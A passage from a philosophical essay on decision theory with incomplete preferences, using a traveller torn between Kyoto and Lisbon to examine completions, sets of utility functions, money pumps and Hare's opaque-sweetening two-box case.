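Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983), calls people's actual preference rankings "fragmentary". He imagines someone with two short rankings of propositions, both of which include T, a proposition that is bound to be true. The first ranking has A and B level at the top, then T, then not-A and not-B level at the bottom. The second runs C, D, T, not-C, not-D. Since this person ranks C above T and T above not-A, we can infer that he prefers C to not-A. But he has no preference between C and A, and he has no idea where the conjunction "A and B" belongs.

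Jeffrey's model for such a person comes from logic. Someone who believes a few thousand sentences has no view about most of the others. By a result called Lindenbaum's lemma, her beliefs are consistent if and only if they can be extended to a consistent assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence of the language. Logicians don't ask anyone to hold that many beliefs. Jeffrey calls these complete assignments "unattainable completions", and they mark which smaller sets of beliefs are consistent. Complete assignments of credences play the same role for him, as do complete preference rankings in the extendability view. The philosophers James Joyce and Mark Kaplan hold versions of this view.

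The usual proof of the lemma takes the sentences one at a time, adding each one if it is consistent with the set so far and adding its negation otherwise. This keeps the set consistent, because a consistent set is always consistent with at least one of the two. Preferences work the same way. If the traveller's preferences have a completion, it ranks the next pair of options, so she can give at least one answer without contradicting herself. If her answer fits some completion, her preferences still have a completion after she gives it, so she can answer the next question the same way.

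### Sets of utility functions

No single number can be the traveller's utility for Kyoto, so it is not obvious how to describe her preferences with utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that a theory without completeness would need "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they thought this less satisfactory and did not develop it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) build on that remark in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, and quote Aumann as saying that he could not see how to work the idea out.

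The usual approach today is to represent an agent's preferences with a set of utility functions. She ranks X at least as high as Y if every function gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y. If at least one function also gives X a higher expected utility, she prefers X. If some functions give X a higher expected utility and others give Y a higher one, she has a gap between X and Y.

On the traveller's scale, a year at home has utility 0 and a year in Lisbon with $50,000 has utility 1. Suppose she ranks Kyoto at least as high as a 30 per cent chance of this top prize (with a year at home otherwise), and an 80 per cent chance at least as high as Kyoto. For Lisbon, the corresponding chances are 40 and 60 per cent. Every function in her set then gives Kyoto a utility from 0.3 to 0.8 and Lisbon a utility from 0.4 to 0.6. One function might give Kyoto 0.7 and Lisbon 0.5, and another might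 give Kyoto 0.45 and Lisbon 0.55. These functions rank the cities in opposite orders, so she has a gap between them. But every function in the set ranks Lisbon with an extra $500 above Lisbon alone, so she prefers Lisbon with the money.

The ranges alone cannot always represent an agent's preferences. Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives*, give conditions under which utility intervals can represent preferences. In an interval order, an agent prefers one option to another when its whole interval lies above the other's. This doesn't work for the traveller if an extra $500 is also too little to make her prefer Kyoto to Lisbon. Lisbon plus $500 must lie entirely above Lisbon, and Kyoto plus $500 entirely above Kyoto. If Lisbon's interval reaches at least as high as Kyoto's, then Lisbon plus $500 also lies entirely above Kyoto,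 and she would have to prefer it to Kyoto, which she doesn't. If Kyoto's interval reaches higher, she would likewise have to prefer Kyoto plus $500 to Lisbon. A set of utility functions avoids this problem because each function assigns utilities to both cities together.

One might object that the theory replaces one falsely precise number with two, and ask why Kyoto's range should stop at exactly 0.8. Jeffrey concedes a similar point about sets of credences to the statistician I. J. Good, who thought that such sets have artificially sharp boundaries and ignore that some members are more acceptable than others. There is a partial answer for someone who forms preferences as she needs them. Her limit is 0.8 because someone asked her about an 80 per cent chance and she had a clear view. She may be unsure about a 79 per cent chance, and nobody has to claim that her preferences change at exactly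 0.8.

### A commitment she never considered

Now suppose the traveller considers a fair coin toss that sends her to Kyoto if it lands heads and to Lisbon if it lands tails. She prefers this to a 55 per cent chance of the top prize. If k and l are her utilities for Kyoto and Lisbon, every completion must satisfy

(k + l)/2 > 0.55, so k + l > 1.1.

Since Lisbon's utility is at most 0.6, Kyoto's must be above 0.5. Nobody has asked her to compare Kyoto with a 50 per cent chance of the top prize, but her other preferences already commit her to preferring Kyoto.

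One can derive this from the axioms without mentioning utilities:

1. She ranks a 60 per cent chance of the top prize at least as high as Lisbon. By independence, she ranks a coin toss between Kyoto and that chance at least as high as a coin toss between Kyoto and Lisbon.
2. She prefers the coin toss between the cities to a 55 per cent chance. By transitivity, she prefers the coin toss between Kyoto and the 60 per cent chance to a 55 per cent chance.
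3. A 55 per cent chance is the same as a coin toss between a 50 per cent chance and a 60 per cent chance. So she prefers heads for Kyoto and tails for the 60 per cent chance to heads for the 50 per cent chance and tails for the 60 per cent chance.
4. These differ only if the coin lands heads. By independence, she prefers Kyoto to the 50 per cent chance.

(The last step uses independence in reverse, removing a common prize instead of adding one. Dubra and colleagues prove that this is legitimate if her preferences are also continuous.)

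*Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* treats this kind of inference in general and compares it to working out the logical consequences of a set of beliefs. If we record an agent's preferences as gambles she accepts, measured in utility, she must also accept any sum of positive multiples of them. The result about Kyoto comes from adding two swaps of a 55 per cent chance for the coin toss to one swap of Lisbon for a 60 per cent chance. Lisbon cancels out, leaving a swap of a 50 per cent chance for Kyoto.

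On the extendability view as stated so far, she need not already prefer Kyoto to the 50 per cent chance before anyone asks. She may have a gap there, as long as she fills it the right way. In *Decision Theory as Philosophy*, Kaplan (1983) set out to defend a decision theory "without idealization or false precision". He replaced completeness with a requirement he called Modest Connectedness, which is stricter than the extendability view.

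Kaplan's theory is about bets, such as $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and the values are amounts of money. Imagine a price list that covers every bet. As Piper reports in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, each list must satisfy Kaplan's principles of ordering and dominance, and the price of a package must equal the sum of the prices of its parts. If $1 on rain costs 30 cents, for example, $1 on no rain must cost 70, since together they pay $1 for certain. Modest Connectedness requires that there be some set of such lists, with at least one member, that matches the agent's preferences in two ways:

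- She is indifferent between two bets exactly when every list gives them the same price.
- She prefers one bet to another exactly when no list gives the second a higher price and at least one list gives the first a higher price.

Where some lists rank A higher and others rank B higher, she has a gap. This removes the false precision. But she is not allowed a gap where the lists agree. Given the traveller's utilities, the principle implies that she already prefers Kyoto to a 50 per cent chance, although she has never thought about it. Taken literally, this is like requiring people to believe everything that follows logically from their beliefs, so the principle still idealises a good deal. On a milder reading, it describes her commitments, which are the answers she would have to give if asked. She can then wait until a choice arises to form a preference, as long as it doesn't contradict those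 commitments.

### One function or many

Aumann's 1962 theory uses a single utility function. If the agent prefers X to Y, the function gives X a higher expected utility, and if she is indifferent, it gives them the same. But it may also put X above Y when she neither prefers one nor is indifferent. For the traveller, one such function gives Kyoto 0.7 and Lisbon 0.5, and another gives Kyoto 0.56 and Lisbon 0.58. Both respect all her preferences, including the one about the coin toss, but someone who saw only the first would wrongly conclude that she prefers Kyoto. Dubra and colleagues object to Aumann's approach because one cannot recover the agent's preferences from his function, which doesn't show where the gaps are.

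Their own theorem assumes that her preferences are transitive and obey independence and a continuity axiom. Under the continuity axiom, if she ranks each lottery in one sequence at least as high as the matching lottery in another, and both sequences approach a limit, she ranks the first limit at least as high as the second. Given these assumptions, there is a set of utility functions such that she ranks X at least as high as Y if and only if every function in the set does. Conversely, any set of continuous utility functions generates preferences that obey these axioms. The theorem covers any finite number of prizes, and also sums of money between two fixed amounts. The set is not quite unique, because adding constants to the functions or including weighted sums of them doesn't change any preference. If her preferences are complete, this reduces to the usual freedom to choose a zero and a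 unit.

For the extendability view, however, Aumann's function is the more important of the two. It ranks every pair of lotteries and respects every preference the agent has, so it provides a completion. Dubra and colleagues show how to get one from a set of functions by taking a weighted average. In the traveller's case, the limits on k and l leave a four-sided region, and its corners are four pairs of utilities:

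| | Kyoto | Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| First corner | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Second corner | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Third corner | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Fourth corner | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The average agrees with a preference if at least one function agrees and none disagrees. Two of the corners are not completions. Their values, 0.5 + 0.6 and 0.7 + 0.4, both add up to 1.1, so the coin toss is only as good as the 55 per cent chance. But the average puts the coin toss at 0.6, which respects her preference. When the set contains infinitely many functions, Dubra and colleagues use weights that shrink fast enough to keep the total finite.

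So anyone whose preferences obey these axioms has a completion, even if those preferences have gaps. Requiring extendability adds something only for people whose preferences do not yet obey the axioms. That includes everyone, because independence alone implies infinitely many preferences from any one preference, and nobody has thought about all of those. In practice, the test applies to the few preferences an agent has actually formed.

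(The picture is similar when credences are unsettled as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy then treats each pair of a credence function and a utility function as a candidate extension of the agent's preferences. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, shows that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms leaves a set of evaluations in which a prize may be worth different amounts in different states. At least one member must be an ordinary pair of credences and utilities.)

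With infinitely many prizes, there may be no completion that a single utility function can represent. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, prove that such a completion always exists if the prizes can be numbered first, second, third and so on, each lottery has finitely many prizes, and the preferences obey independence and a mild continuity axiom. If there are too many prizes to number this way, the result can fail, and they give an example of preferences that a set of functions represents perfectly but no single function preserves. The example includes an endless queue of prizes, each better than the next, that is too long to number. A single function would have to leave a gap between the utility of each prize and that of the next. Each gap would contain a different fraction, but fractions can be numbered, so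 there are too few of them for all the gaps.

*Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) shows that even sets of utility functions cannot represent certain lexicographic preferences. Suppose someone always prefers the safer city, however small the difference, and considers money only when two cities are equally safe. If one of her functions gave any weight to money, a small enough difference in safety would not outweigh $500, and the function would fail to rank the safer city higher. Every function must therefore ignore money, so none can represent her preference for more of it when safety is equal. Her preferences have no gaps, but the representation fails because they are not continuous.

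These difficulties don't arise for the traveller and her few prizes, but they are a reason not to assume that a ranking of "every conceivable option" will be well behaved. The results are also sensitive to their assumptions. Aumann published a correction in 1964 because one of his theorems was false as stated and needed either a stronger continuity assumption or a restriction on the preferences.

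### Settling on a city

The traveller now has to choose between the tickets and wants to settle her preference. Some completions put Lisbon first and others put Kyoto first. She could also be indifferent, for example with both cities at 0.58. Her decision about this pair affects what she may say about others.

If she settles on Lisbon, then l is greater than k. Since the two add up to more than 1.1, l must be greater than 0.55. And since l is at most 0.6, k must be below 0.6. If she settles on Kyoto, k must be greater than 0.55 for the same reason, but l can still be anywhere in its old range.

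| | Kyoto's utility | Lisbon's utility |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| After the coin-toss preference | above 0.5, up to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| If she then settles on Lisbon | above 0.5, below 0.6 | above 0.55, up to 0.6 |
| If she settles on Kyoto instead | above 0.55, up to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

Settling on Lisbon therefore commits her to much more. If someone later offers her a choice between Kyoto and a 65 per cent chance of the top prize, she has to prefer the chance of the prize. If she had settled on Kyoto, she could have preferred either.

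The order in which decisions arise can also affect which country she spends the year in. Suppose she is inclined to choose Lisbon over Kyoto, and also Kyoto over a 65 per cent chance. She can adopt either preference at this stage, but no completion contains both, since Lisbon's utility would have to be above 0.65. If the choice of cities comes first, she chooses Lisbon and must later take the 65 per cent chance over Kyoto. If the lottery comes first, she chooses Kyoto over the 65 per cent chance, which puts Kyoto's utility above 0.65, so she must later choose Kyoto over Lisbon.

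Someone who wanted her to go to Kyoto could exploit this by asking about the lottery first. She had no preference between the cities at the outset, so she would not end up with anything worse by her own standards, but she might well resent being steered. If she can see both questions coming, she can consider them together and decide which inclination matters more to her. If she can't, it is hard to see what else she should have done. A complete ranking would protect her from such manipulation once she had it. But if nothing in her earlier attitudes favoured either city, she would have had to build that ranking by answering questions in some order, and she could have been steered in the same way then.

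Earlier preferences constrain her only while she keeps them. Extendability is a condition on the preferences she has at one time, so she can still change her mind. If she learns that the Lisbon flat has no heating, she may drop her preference for Lisbon and everything she inferred from it. But she can't consistently keep that preference and ignore it.

The procedure therefore works only if she remembers the preferences she has already formed. Suppose she settles on Lisbon over Kyoto. Later, someone offers her a choice between Kyoto and a 65 per cent chance. She still prefers Lisbon to Kyoto but doesn't think of it, and she forms a preference for Kyoto over the 65 per cent chance. She already prefers a 65 per cent chance to Lisbon, since her limit for Lisbon is 60. She now prefers Lisbon to Kyoto, Kyoto to the 65 per cent chance, and the 65 per cent chance to Lisbon. A dealer could exploit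 this cycle as the dean exploited the professor's.

She has to remember the coin-toss preference itself as well as the latest range for each city, because that preference links the two cities. After she forms it, the ranges allow her to rank a 52 per cent chance above Lisbon and a 55 per cent chance above Kyoto. If she does both, her two utilities add up to less than 1.07, but the coin-toss preference requires more than 1.1. She can keep a list of the preferences she has formed and work out their implications again whenever a new question comes up. This is far less to store than a complete ranking, but the list gets longer with every decision.

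After any finite number of answers, she still has a completion. An infinite series of answers can leave her without one, even if each answer is fine when she gives it. Suppose she says that Kyoto is better than a 50 per cent chance but worse than a 51 per cent chance, then worse than a 50.1 per cent chance, then worse than a 50.01 per cent chance, and so on. After each answer, a utility slightly above 0.5 is still possible, but no number satisfies all the answers. This problem can't arise for someone who makes only finitely many decisions.

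### Why a possible completion should matter

The traveller will never have a complete ranking. Why should it matter to her whether one could exist?

If a set of beliefs has no consistent extension, the beliefs cannot all be true. Preferences are not true or false in the same way, so the analogy with logic doesn't by itself explain what is wrong with preferences that have no completion.

A better explanation comes from what happens when no completion exists. Suppose the traveller has these three preferences:

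- a coin toss between Kyoto and Lisbon over a 55 per cent chance of the top prize
- a 60 per cent chance over Lisbon
- a 50 per cent chance over Kyoto

None of these preferences looks like part of a cycle, and any two of them are compatible. But the first two imply that Kyoto is better than a 50 per cent chance, so all three together have no completion. A dealer can exploit this by having her draw a card that gives her a 55 per cent chance with probability 1/2, Lisbon with probability 1/4 and Kyoto with probability 1/4. Whichever she draws, he offers to swap it for the option she prefers, for one cent. Before the swap, her overall chances are 25 per cent for Kyoto, 25 per cent for Lisbon, 27.5 per cent for the top prize and 22.5 per cent for a year at home. The swap leaves these chances unchanged, yet she is willing to pay a cent for it whatever she draws.

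By a standard theorem about linear inequalities, for any finite list of strict preferences between lotteries with finitely many prizes, either some utility function respects them all, or mixing the preferred options in some proportions gives the same lottery as mixing the less preferred options in the same proportions. A completion therefore guarantees that no such mixture exists, which gives the traveller a reason to care whether her preferences have one even if she never ranks another pair. The results about avoiding sure losses in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* depend on a similar condition.

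This defence is only as strong as the axioms that the completion has to obey. Someone who rejects independence because of Allais's gambles might see nothing wrong with the three preferences. She could say that she cares about the risk in each option she faces, and that the dealer's overall percentages do not matter once she has drawn her card. She can still accept a version of the extendability view in which the completion need only be transitive, but that version would rule out much less.

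A different objection concerns gaps that the agent does not regard as open questions. She may have compared losing the pyramids with losing the giant panda and concluded that neither loss is worse and that they are not equally bad. A completion agrees with all her preferences but contradicts this judgment. In logic, a complete set of sentences doesn't contradict someone who has merely suspended judgment, but this agent has reached a verdict. If such verdicts can be correct, a single complete ranking misrepresents her. The defender can reply that the completion is just a test for hidden contradictions and that nobody is advising her to adopt it. Kaplan's version handles the objection better because it describes her by a set of lists, and the disagreement between them preserves the gap.

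In simple cases, the traveller's preferences between two cities can fit into a ranking that also includes Oslo, peach ice cream and Shakespeare without being constrained any further. If she has no preferences involving Oslo, one can complete her preferences over the options she does care about and then give Oslo any utility. A new option adds constraints only if she has preferences about it or it is connected to the old ones, as "Lisbon in winter" is connected to "Lisbon".

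### How hard it is to check

For lotteries with known probabilities, the traveller can check whether a completion exists by solving a list of linear inequalities like k + l > 1.1. She can do this by hand for two cities, and a computer can do it quickly for thousands of options. The check is harder when she has settled neither her credences nor her utilities. If she prefers a bet that wins her a trip to Kyoto if it rains over one that wins her a trip to Lisbon if it is sunny, the inequality multiplies an unknown credence by an unknown utility. No general method solves large numbers of these inequalities as quickly.

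Logical connections between options cause more serious trouble. In Jeffrey's example, someone has credence 0.3 in A and 0.8 in B. As far as she knows, A and B could both be true, so her credence in "A and B" may be anything from 0.1 to 0.3. Later, she discovers that A and B are logically incompatible. Her credence in "A and B" must now be zero, and her credence in "A or B" would have to be 1.1, which is above the maximum of 1, so she has to change her credence in A, in B, or in both. The same can happen with preferences over bets on A and B.

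On the strict version of the extendability view, this person was inconsistent from the start, because her preferences never had a completion. That is harsh if mathematicians took a century to find the incompatibility. There is no general logical method for finding every such incompatibility, so even an agent who checks each new preference carefully can wrongly think her preferences have a completion. A more forgiving version would require only that they have one as far as she can tell after reasonable effort. This fits the as-needed view better, because someone who can wait to form preferences can also wait to repair them. But extendability doesn't determine which of the two numbers she should change. She could become consistent again by lowering her credence in A to 0.2, lowering her credence in B to 0.7, or changing both.

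## Choosing under uncertainty while some comparisons are unsettled

An agent can remember all her preferences, keep them consistent and still face a choice that they don't obviously settle. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of the traveller's two tickets goes in which of two closed boxes. He then adds a dollar to the right-hand box and tells her to take one box.

| | Heads | Tails |
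|---|---|---|
| Right box | Lisbon plus $1 | Kyoto plus $1 |
| Left box | Kyoto | Lisbon |

The philosopher Caspar Hare devised this case. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) discusses people whose lack of preference is "insensitive to mild sweetening". The traveller is one of them, because she would rather have either city with the dollar than without it, but adding a dollar to one city is not enough to make her prefer it to the other. She is clearly permitted to take the right box, but it is less clear whether she is required to.

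### Chances and states

One way to decide is to compare the chances. Each box gives her a 50 per cent chance of each city, and the right box also gives her a dollar. If a completion assigns utility 0.7 to Kyoto, 0.5 to Lisbon and d to the dollar, the left box has expected utility 0.6 and the right box has 0.5 × (0.5 + d) + 0.5 × (0.7 + d) = 0.6 + d. If Kyoto has 0.56 and Lisbon 0.58, the left box has 0.57 and the right box has 0.57 + d. The dollar might be worth more to her in one city than in the other, but she wants it in both, so the right box has the higher expected utility on every completion.

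She could instead consider each way the coin may have landed. If it landed heads, the right box contains Lisbon plus $1 and the left box contains Kyoto. If it landed tails, the right box contains Kyoto plus $1 and the left box contains Lisbon. She has no preference between the two prizes in either case, so she knows that she would have no preference between the boxes if she could look inside them.

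Bales, Cohen and Handfield explain in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that Hare built a decision rule on each line of thought. Under prospectism, an agent may choose an option if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one completion of her preferences, so the traveller must take the right-hand box. Deferentialism lets her adopt the attitude she would have if fully informed, so she may take either box.

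Hare leaned towards prospectism. He argued that the dollar gives the traveller a reason to take the right box, and that she has no reason to take the left one instead. He also compared the case with a simpler one, where a coin decides which ticket goes into a single box and she can take the box with or without a dollar. She must clearly take the dollar in that case. Her chances of each outcome are the same in both cases, so if only those chances matter, she must also take the right box when there are two.

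### Competitiveness

Bales and colleagues think Hare chose the wrong rule. They call an action competitive if, in every state, its consequence is no worse than the consequence of any alternative. Their criterion for decision theories is this:

**Competitiveness:** "If an action alpha is competitive, it is rationally permissible to perform alpha."

They apply it only when the agent's choice does not affect how probable the states are. Otherwise someone who hears an air-raid siren could reason that she will either die or survive, and that in both cases she would rather not spend the night in a shelter.

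Taking the left box is competitive, so by this criterion the traveller may take it. In the single-box case, leaving the dollar is not competitive, because she would prefer to have the dollar whichever ticket is in the box. This explains why she must take the dollar in the single-box case but not in the two-box case, although the chances are the same in both.

To show what is wrong with Hare's appeal to reasons, Bales and colleagues describe a man whose clothes have burned in a fire. A charity has filled two boxes according to a coin toss and offers him one of them.

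| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Formal-wear voucher, a suit, $1 | Casual-wear voucher, $1 |
| Left box | Casual-wear voucher, a suit | Formal-wear voucher |

He has a preference gap between the two vouchers on their own. But he would much rather have the casual-wear voucher together with a suit than any of the other outcomes, because he would then have clothes for every occasion, so he should take the left box. Yet the boxes give him equal chances of each voucher and of the suit, taken separately, and only the right box contains a dollar. Hare's argument therefore implies that he should take the right box.

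This is a good objection to counting reasons item by item, but not to prospectism. Prospectism evaluates whole outcomes, and it also implies that he should take the left box if he values the winning combination enough.

Bales and colleagues also object to how prospectism treats the odds. In the single-box case, the traveller must take the dollar however likely each ticket is. In the two-box case, prospectism requires the right box only if the odds are almost exactly even. Suppose there is a 51 per cent chance that Kyoto is in the right box. On some completions, Lisbon is worth nearly $6,000 more to her than Kyoto, so the left box's extra two percentage points of chance of Lisbon are worth up to $120, far more than the dollar. Prospectism then lets her take either box. Bales and colleagues find this a surprising mismatch with the intuition that was supposed to support the theory. But at those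 odds the left box is more likely to send her to Lisbon, which matters to her, and it would be strange if a dollar were enough to decide between the boxes.

### If neither box is worse, why care about the dollar?

The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield argues that the traveller may take the left box because decision theory is supposed to help people with limited information get what they value. If the traveller knows that the right box contains nothing more valuable than the left, a theory that forbids taking the left box requires something beyond what she cares about. Schoenfield concludes that an agent may always choose an option if she knows that no alternative is in fact more valuable.

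In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Ryan Doody replies on prospectism's behalf that even some standard theories violate Schoenfield's principle. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. You know that taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed box, whatever she predicted. But according to evidential decision theory, you should take only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. Doody thinks this theory is wrong, but its existence shows that one can hold a different conception of rationality from Schoenfield's.

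One such conception is that rational choices are those an agent can explain. If the traveller took the right box, she can say that it had a dollar in it. If she took the left box, she can't cite the chance of going to Kyoto, because the right box gave her the same chance. She also can't explain her choice by saying that the left box was no worse, since that was true of the right box too.

Doody then argues against prospectism with a case in which the traveller would have a view. The traveller can pay ten cents for the right box or roll a die. If she rolls a one, she gets the left box, and otherwise she gets the right box free.

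| | Heads, die shows one | Heads, any other number | Tails, die shows one | Tails, any other number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Lisbon plus 90¢ | Lisbon plus 90¢ | Kyoto plus 90¢ | Kyoto plus 90¢ |
| Roll | Kyoto | Lisbon plus $1 | Lisbon | Kyoto plus $1 |

Both options give her even chances of the two cities. Paying leaves her with 90 cents and rolling with about 83 cents on average, so if she values small sums in proportion to their size, she must pay, according to prospectism. But she would not prefer the result of paying in any state, and there is a five in six chance that she would prefer the result of rolling. If she rolls, she can explain that she was likely to save ten cents. Doody concludes that an agent may choose an option if, compared with each alternative, it is never worse and sometimes better.

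A prospectist can answer that this explanation leaves out the remaining sixth of the cases, where rolling costs the agent 90 cents. She has no overall preference in those cases because the city changes too, but the city is as likely to change one way as the other, and she loses the same amount of money either way. The case is still awkward for prospectism, because the theory implies that rolling is irrational, not merely that paying is preferable.

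### Swapping heads and tails

Bales and colleagues find it at least as plausible that when some options are competitive and others are not, the agent must choose a competitive one. This would oblige the traveller to roll the die. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that Doody's reasons for allowing her to roll also support a preference for rolling. But the general requirement to prefer such options leads to a cycle. Consider three gambles on three equally likely states:

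| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Lisbon plus $1 | Kyoto | Lisbon |
| Gamble 2 | Lisbon | Lisbon plus $1 | Kyoto |
| Gamble 3 | Kyoto | Lisbon | Lisbon plus $1 |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 in state 1, and she has no preference between them in the other states. In the same way, gamble 2 beats gamble 3, and gamble 3 beats gamble 1. Yet all three give her the same chances. Doody also rejects the requirement because of such cycles and keeps only the permission. The permission allows her to refuse to trade in a circle, but doesn't stop her from doing so.

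Francis and Gustafsson defend stochastic dominance, the principle that an agent must prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, the first is at least as likely to give her something at least as good, and for some outcome it is more likely to. This principle requires her to choose the right-hand box. Ralf Bader had already argued in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) that the principle holds even when some outcomes are not comparable.

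They first argue against the idea that she may defer to her informed self. Suppose both boxes contained tickets to Lisbon, and a coin toss decided which of them also contained a dollar. She knows that she would not be indifferent between the boxes if she could see inside, but until she can, she should be. So an agent cannot always adopt an attitude merely because she is certain she would have it if she knew more, and deferentialists must explain why she may do so when the attitude is a lack of preference.

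Their main argument uses an outcome that is worse than either city in every respect, such as a year in prison. If the traveller has an even chance of Lisbon or prison, it shouldn't matter to her whether heads or tails brings Lisbon. The same goes for Kyoto and prison. Now consider four gambles on three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lisbon | Kyoto | Prison |
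| B | Prison | Kyoto | Lisbon |
| C | Kyoto | Prison | Lisbon |
| D | Kyoto | Lisbon | Prison |

Each gamble is the one above it with prison and a city swapped. If a swap of this kind never matters, she is indifferent between A and B, between B and C, and between C and D, and so, by transitivity, between A and D. A and D have the same outcome in state 3, so by Savage's sure-thing principle she can ignore that state. In the other two states, both gambles give an even chance of Lisbon or Kyoto, but with the cities in opposite states. She must therefore be indifferent about which state brings which city, although she has a gap between the cities. In the two-box case, she is then indifferent between the left box and the right box without its dollar. The dollar improves the right box in both states, so she must prefer the right box with the dollar.

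This is the strongest argument for the right box, because it does not assume that only chances matter when preferences have gaps. Anyone who keeps Competitiveness has to reject transitivity, the sure-thing principle, or the claim that swapping Lisbon and prison makes no difference. The last is very hard to deny, and none of the three relies on a ranking of Lisbon against Kyoto.

### Apples, oranges and independence

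Prospectism has a stranger consequence. Suppose the traveller thinks about a year in Oslo and finds it exactly as good as a 55 per cent chance of the top prize on her scale. She already prefers a coin toss between Kyoto and Lisbon to that chance, so she also prefers the coin toss to Oslo. But she prefers neither Kyoto nor Lisbon to Oslo. It seems odd to give it up for a gamble that is certain to leave her somewhere she doesn't prefer to Oslo.

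Harvey Lederman proposes a principle against this in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. Negative dominance says that if an agent prefers one lottery to another, she prefers at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. This is almost beyond dispute for an agent with no gaps in her preferences, because if she prefers no outcome of the first lottery to any outcome of the second, then the worst outcome of the second is at least as good for her as the best outcome of the first.

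The traveller could satisfy the principle by dropping her preference for the coin toss, but Lederman shows that the independence axiom can require an agent to have such a preference. A shopper, for example, likes apples and oranges but has no fixed rate of exchange between them. She has a preference gap between keeping what she has and trading two oranges for four apples, and another between keeping what she has and trading two apples for four oranges. When a gamble involves only one fruit, she judges it by its average outcome, so she is indifferent to a fair coin toss for four apples, or for four oranges.

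1. By independence, she is also indifferent between keeping what she has and a lottery with four equally likely results: gaining four apples, losing four apples, gaining four oranges and losing four oranges.
2. Now add four oranges to the result where she loses four apples, and four apples to the result where she loses four oranges. By independence, she prefers this improved lottery to keeping what she has.
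3. In two of the improved results she gains four oranges, and either loses four apples or keeps her apples as they are. Only the apples vary, so together these are as good to her as gaining four oranges and losing two apples. Similarly, the other two results are as good as gaining four apples and losing two oranges.
4. By independence, she prefers a coin toss between those two trades to keeping what she has.

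But she prefers neither trade to keeping what she has, so she violates negative dominance. The argument does not depend on her going strictly by averages, since Lederman proves similar results for people who value each extra apple less than the one before. We can avoid the conflict by ruling out having both gaps at once, but it would be arbitrary to let her be undecided about giving up oranges for apples and not about giving up apples for oranges.

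So preference gaps of this kind, independence and negative dominance cannot all be rational together, and the various parties give up different ones:

| | Gives up | Two-box case |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders of completeness | Gaps | Right box |
| Prospectism, Francis and Gustafsson | Negative dominance | Right box |
| Lederman | Independence | Right box |
| Deferentialism | Independence | Either box |

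Lederman's theory requires the traveller to take the right-hand box because it includes stochastic dominance. Negative dominance allows this choice, since the traveller prefers Lisbon plus $1, a possible outcome of the right-hand box, to Lisbon, a possible outcome of the left-hand one. His theory uses averages only for lotteries whose outcomes the agent can all compare with one another. He admits that he has found no simple formula for utility to go with it. He also notes that the usual excuse for violating independence, that mixing lotteries can take away someone's security, doesn't seem to apply to the shopper.

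Francis and Gustafsson reject negative dominance using an example of two job contracts. The plain contract pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. The mystery contract is equally likely to pay $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, an average of $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amount would sensibly choose the plain contract, even if she does not prefer it to either of the mystery contract's possible outcomes. They argue that negative dominance makes her care about whether one outcome is better than another overall, when she cares about money and holidays.

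Repetition gives another reason not to refuse such gambles. If the shopper accepts the coin toss between the two trades 100 times, she has an over 99.9 per cent chance of ending up with more apples and more oranges. Negative dominance allows her to accept the whole series, because some of its outcomes are better than what she has. But if she considers each toss separately and refuses every time, she misses a nearly certain gain in both fruits.

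*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses negative dominance to argue that there are no gaps in the ranking of how good lives and outcomes are. It concedes that the most natural reply is to reject the principle, especially for those who think a gap is indeterminacy between several complete rankings, but they must then abandon deferentialism too. *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents a further impossibility result, that no decision theory that allows gaps can satisfy several independently plausible constraints together. A defender of completeness avoids all these conflicts, but only by insisting that the shopper must have an exact rate of exchange.

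### Acting before the preference exists

On the as-needed view, the traveller can wait to compare Lisbon and Kyoto until a decision requires it, but the boxes show that it can be unclear when a decision does. She has to choose a box now, and the value of each box depends on a comparison she has not made. She could make it on the spot, but she would take the right box whether she settled on Lisbon, Kyoto or indifference, so under prospectism she should take it without settling anything. If the odds were 51 to 49, her answer would matter, because some completions would favour one box and some the other. She would then have a reason to compare the cities first, although under prospectism she could still pick either box without doing so.

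The argument from deference is also weaker for someone who hasn't yet settled how two options compare. If the traveller expects to form a preference between the cities once she has to live with one of them, she can't be sure that her informed self would have no preference between the boxes. If she came to prefer Kyoto, she would wish she had taken the box containing it, and Kyoto is equally likely to be in either box. The argument fits better where someone has compared two things and concluded that neither is better and that they are not equally good.

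Other rules are possible when an agent lacks a preference because her beliefs are unsettled. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, proposes that this happens when she is not confident enough in the relevant beliefs, given how much is at stake. She could still choose by relying only on the beliefs in which she is confident enough.

A rule for single choices does not protect the traveller over a series of them. Prospectism lets her make both of the dealer's swaps and lose $500, because each swap is an improvement under some completion of her preferences. Bales and colleagues recognise that agents with gaps face this danger, but they set it aside. If the traveller uses prospectism and wants to keep her $500, she must also either follow a rule that takes her past choices into account, such as Thornley's, or stick with the preference that her first choice expressed.

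## Preferences constructed at the moment of decision

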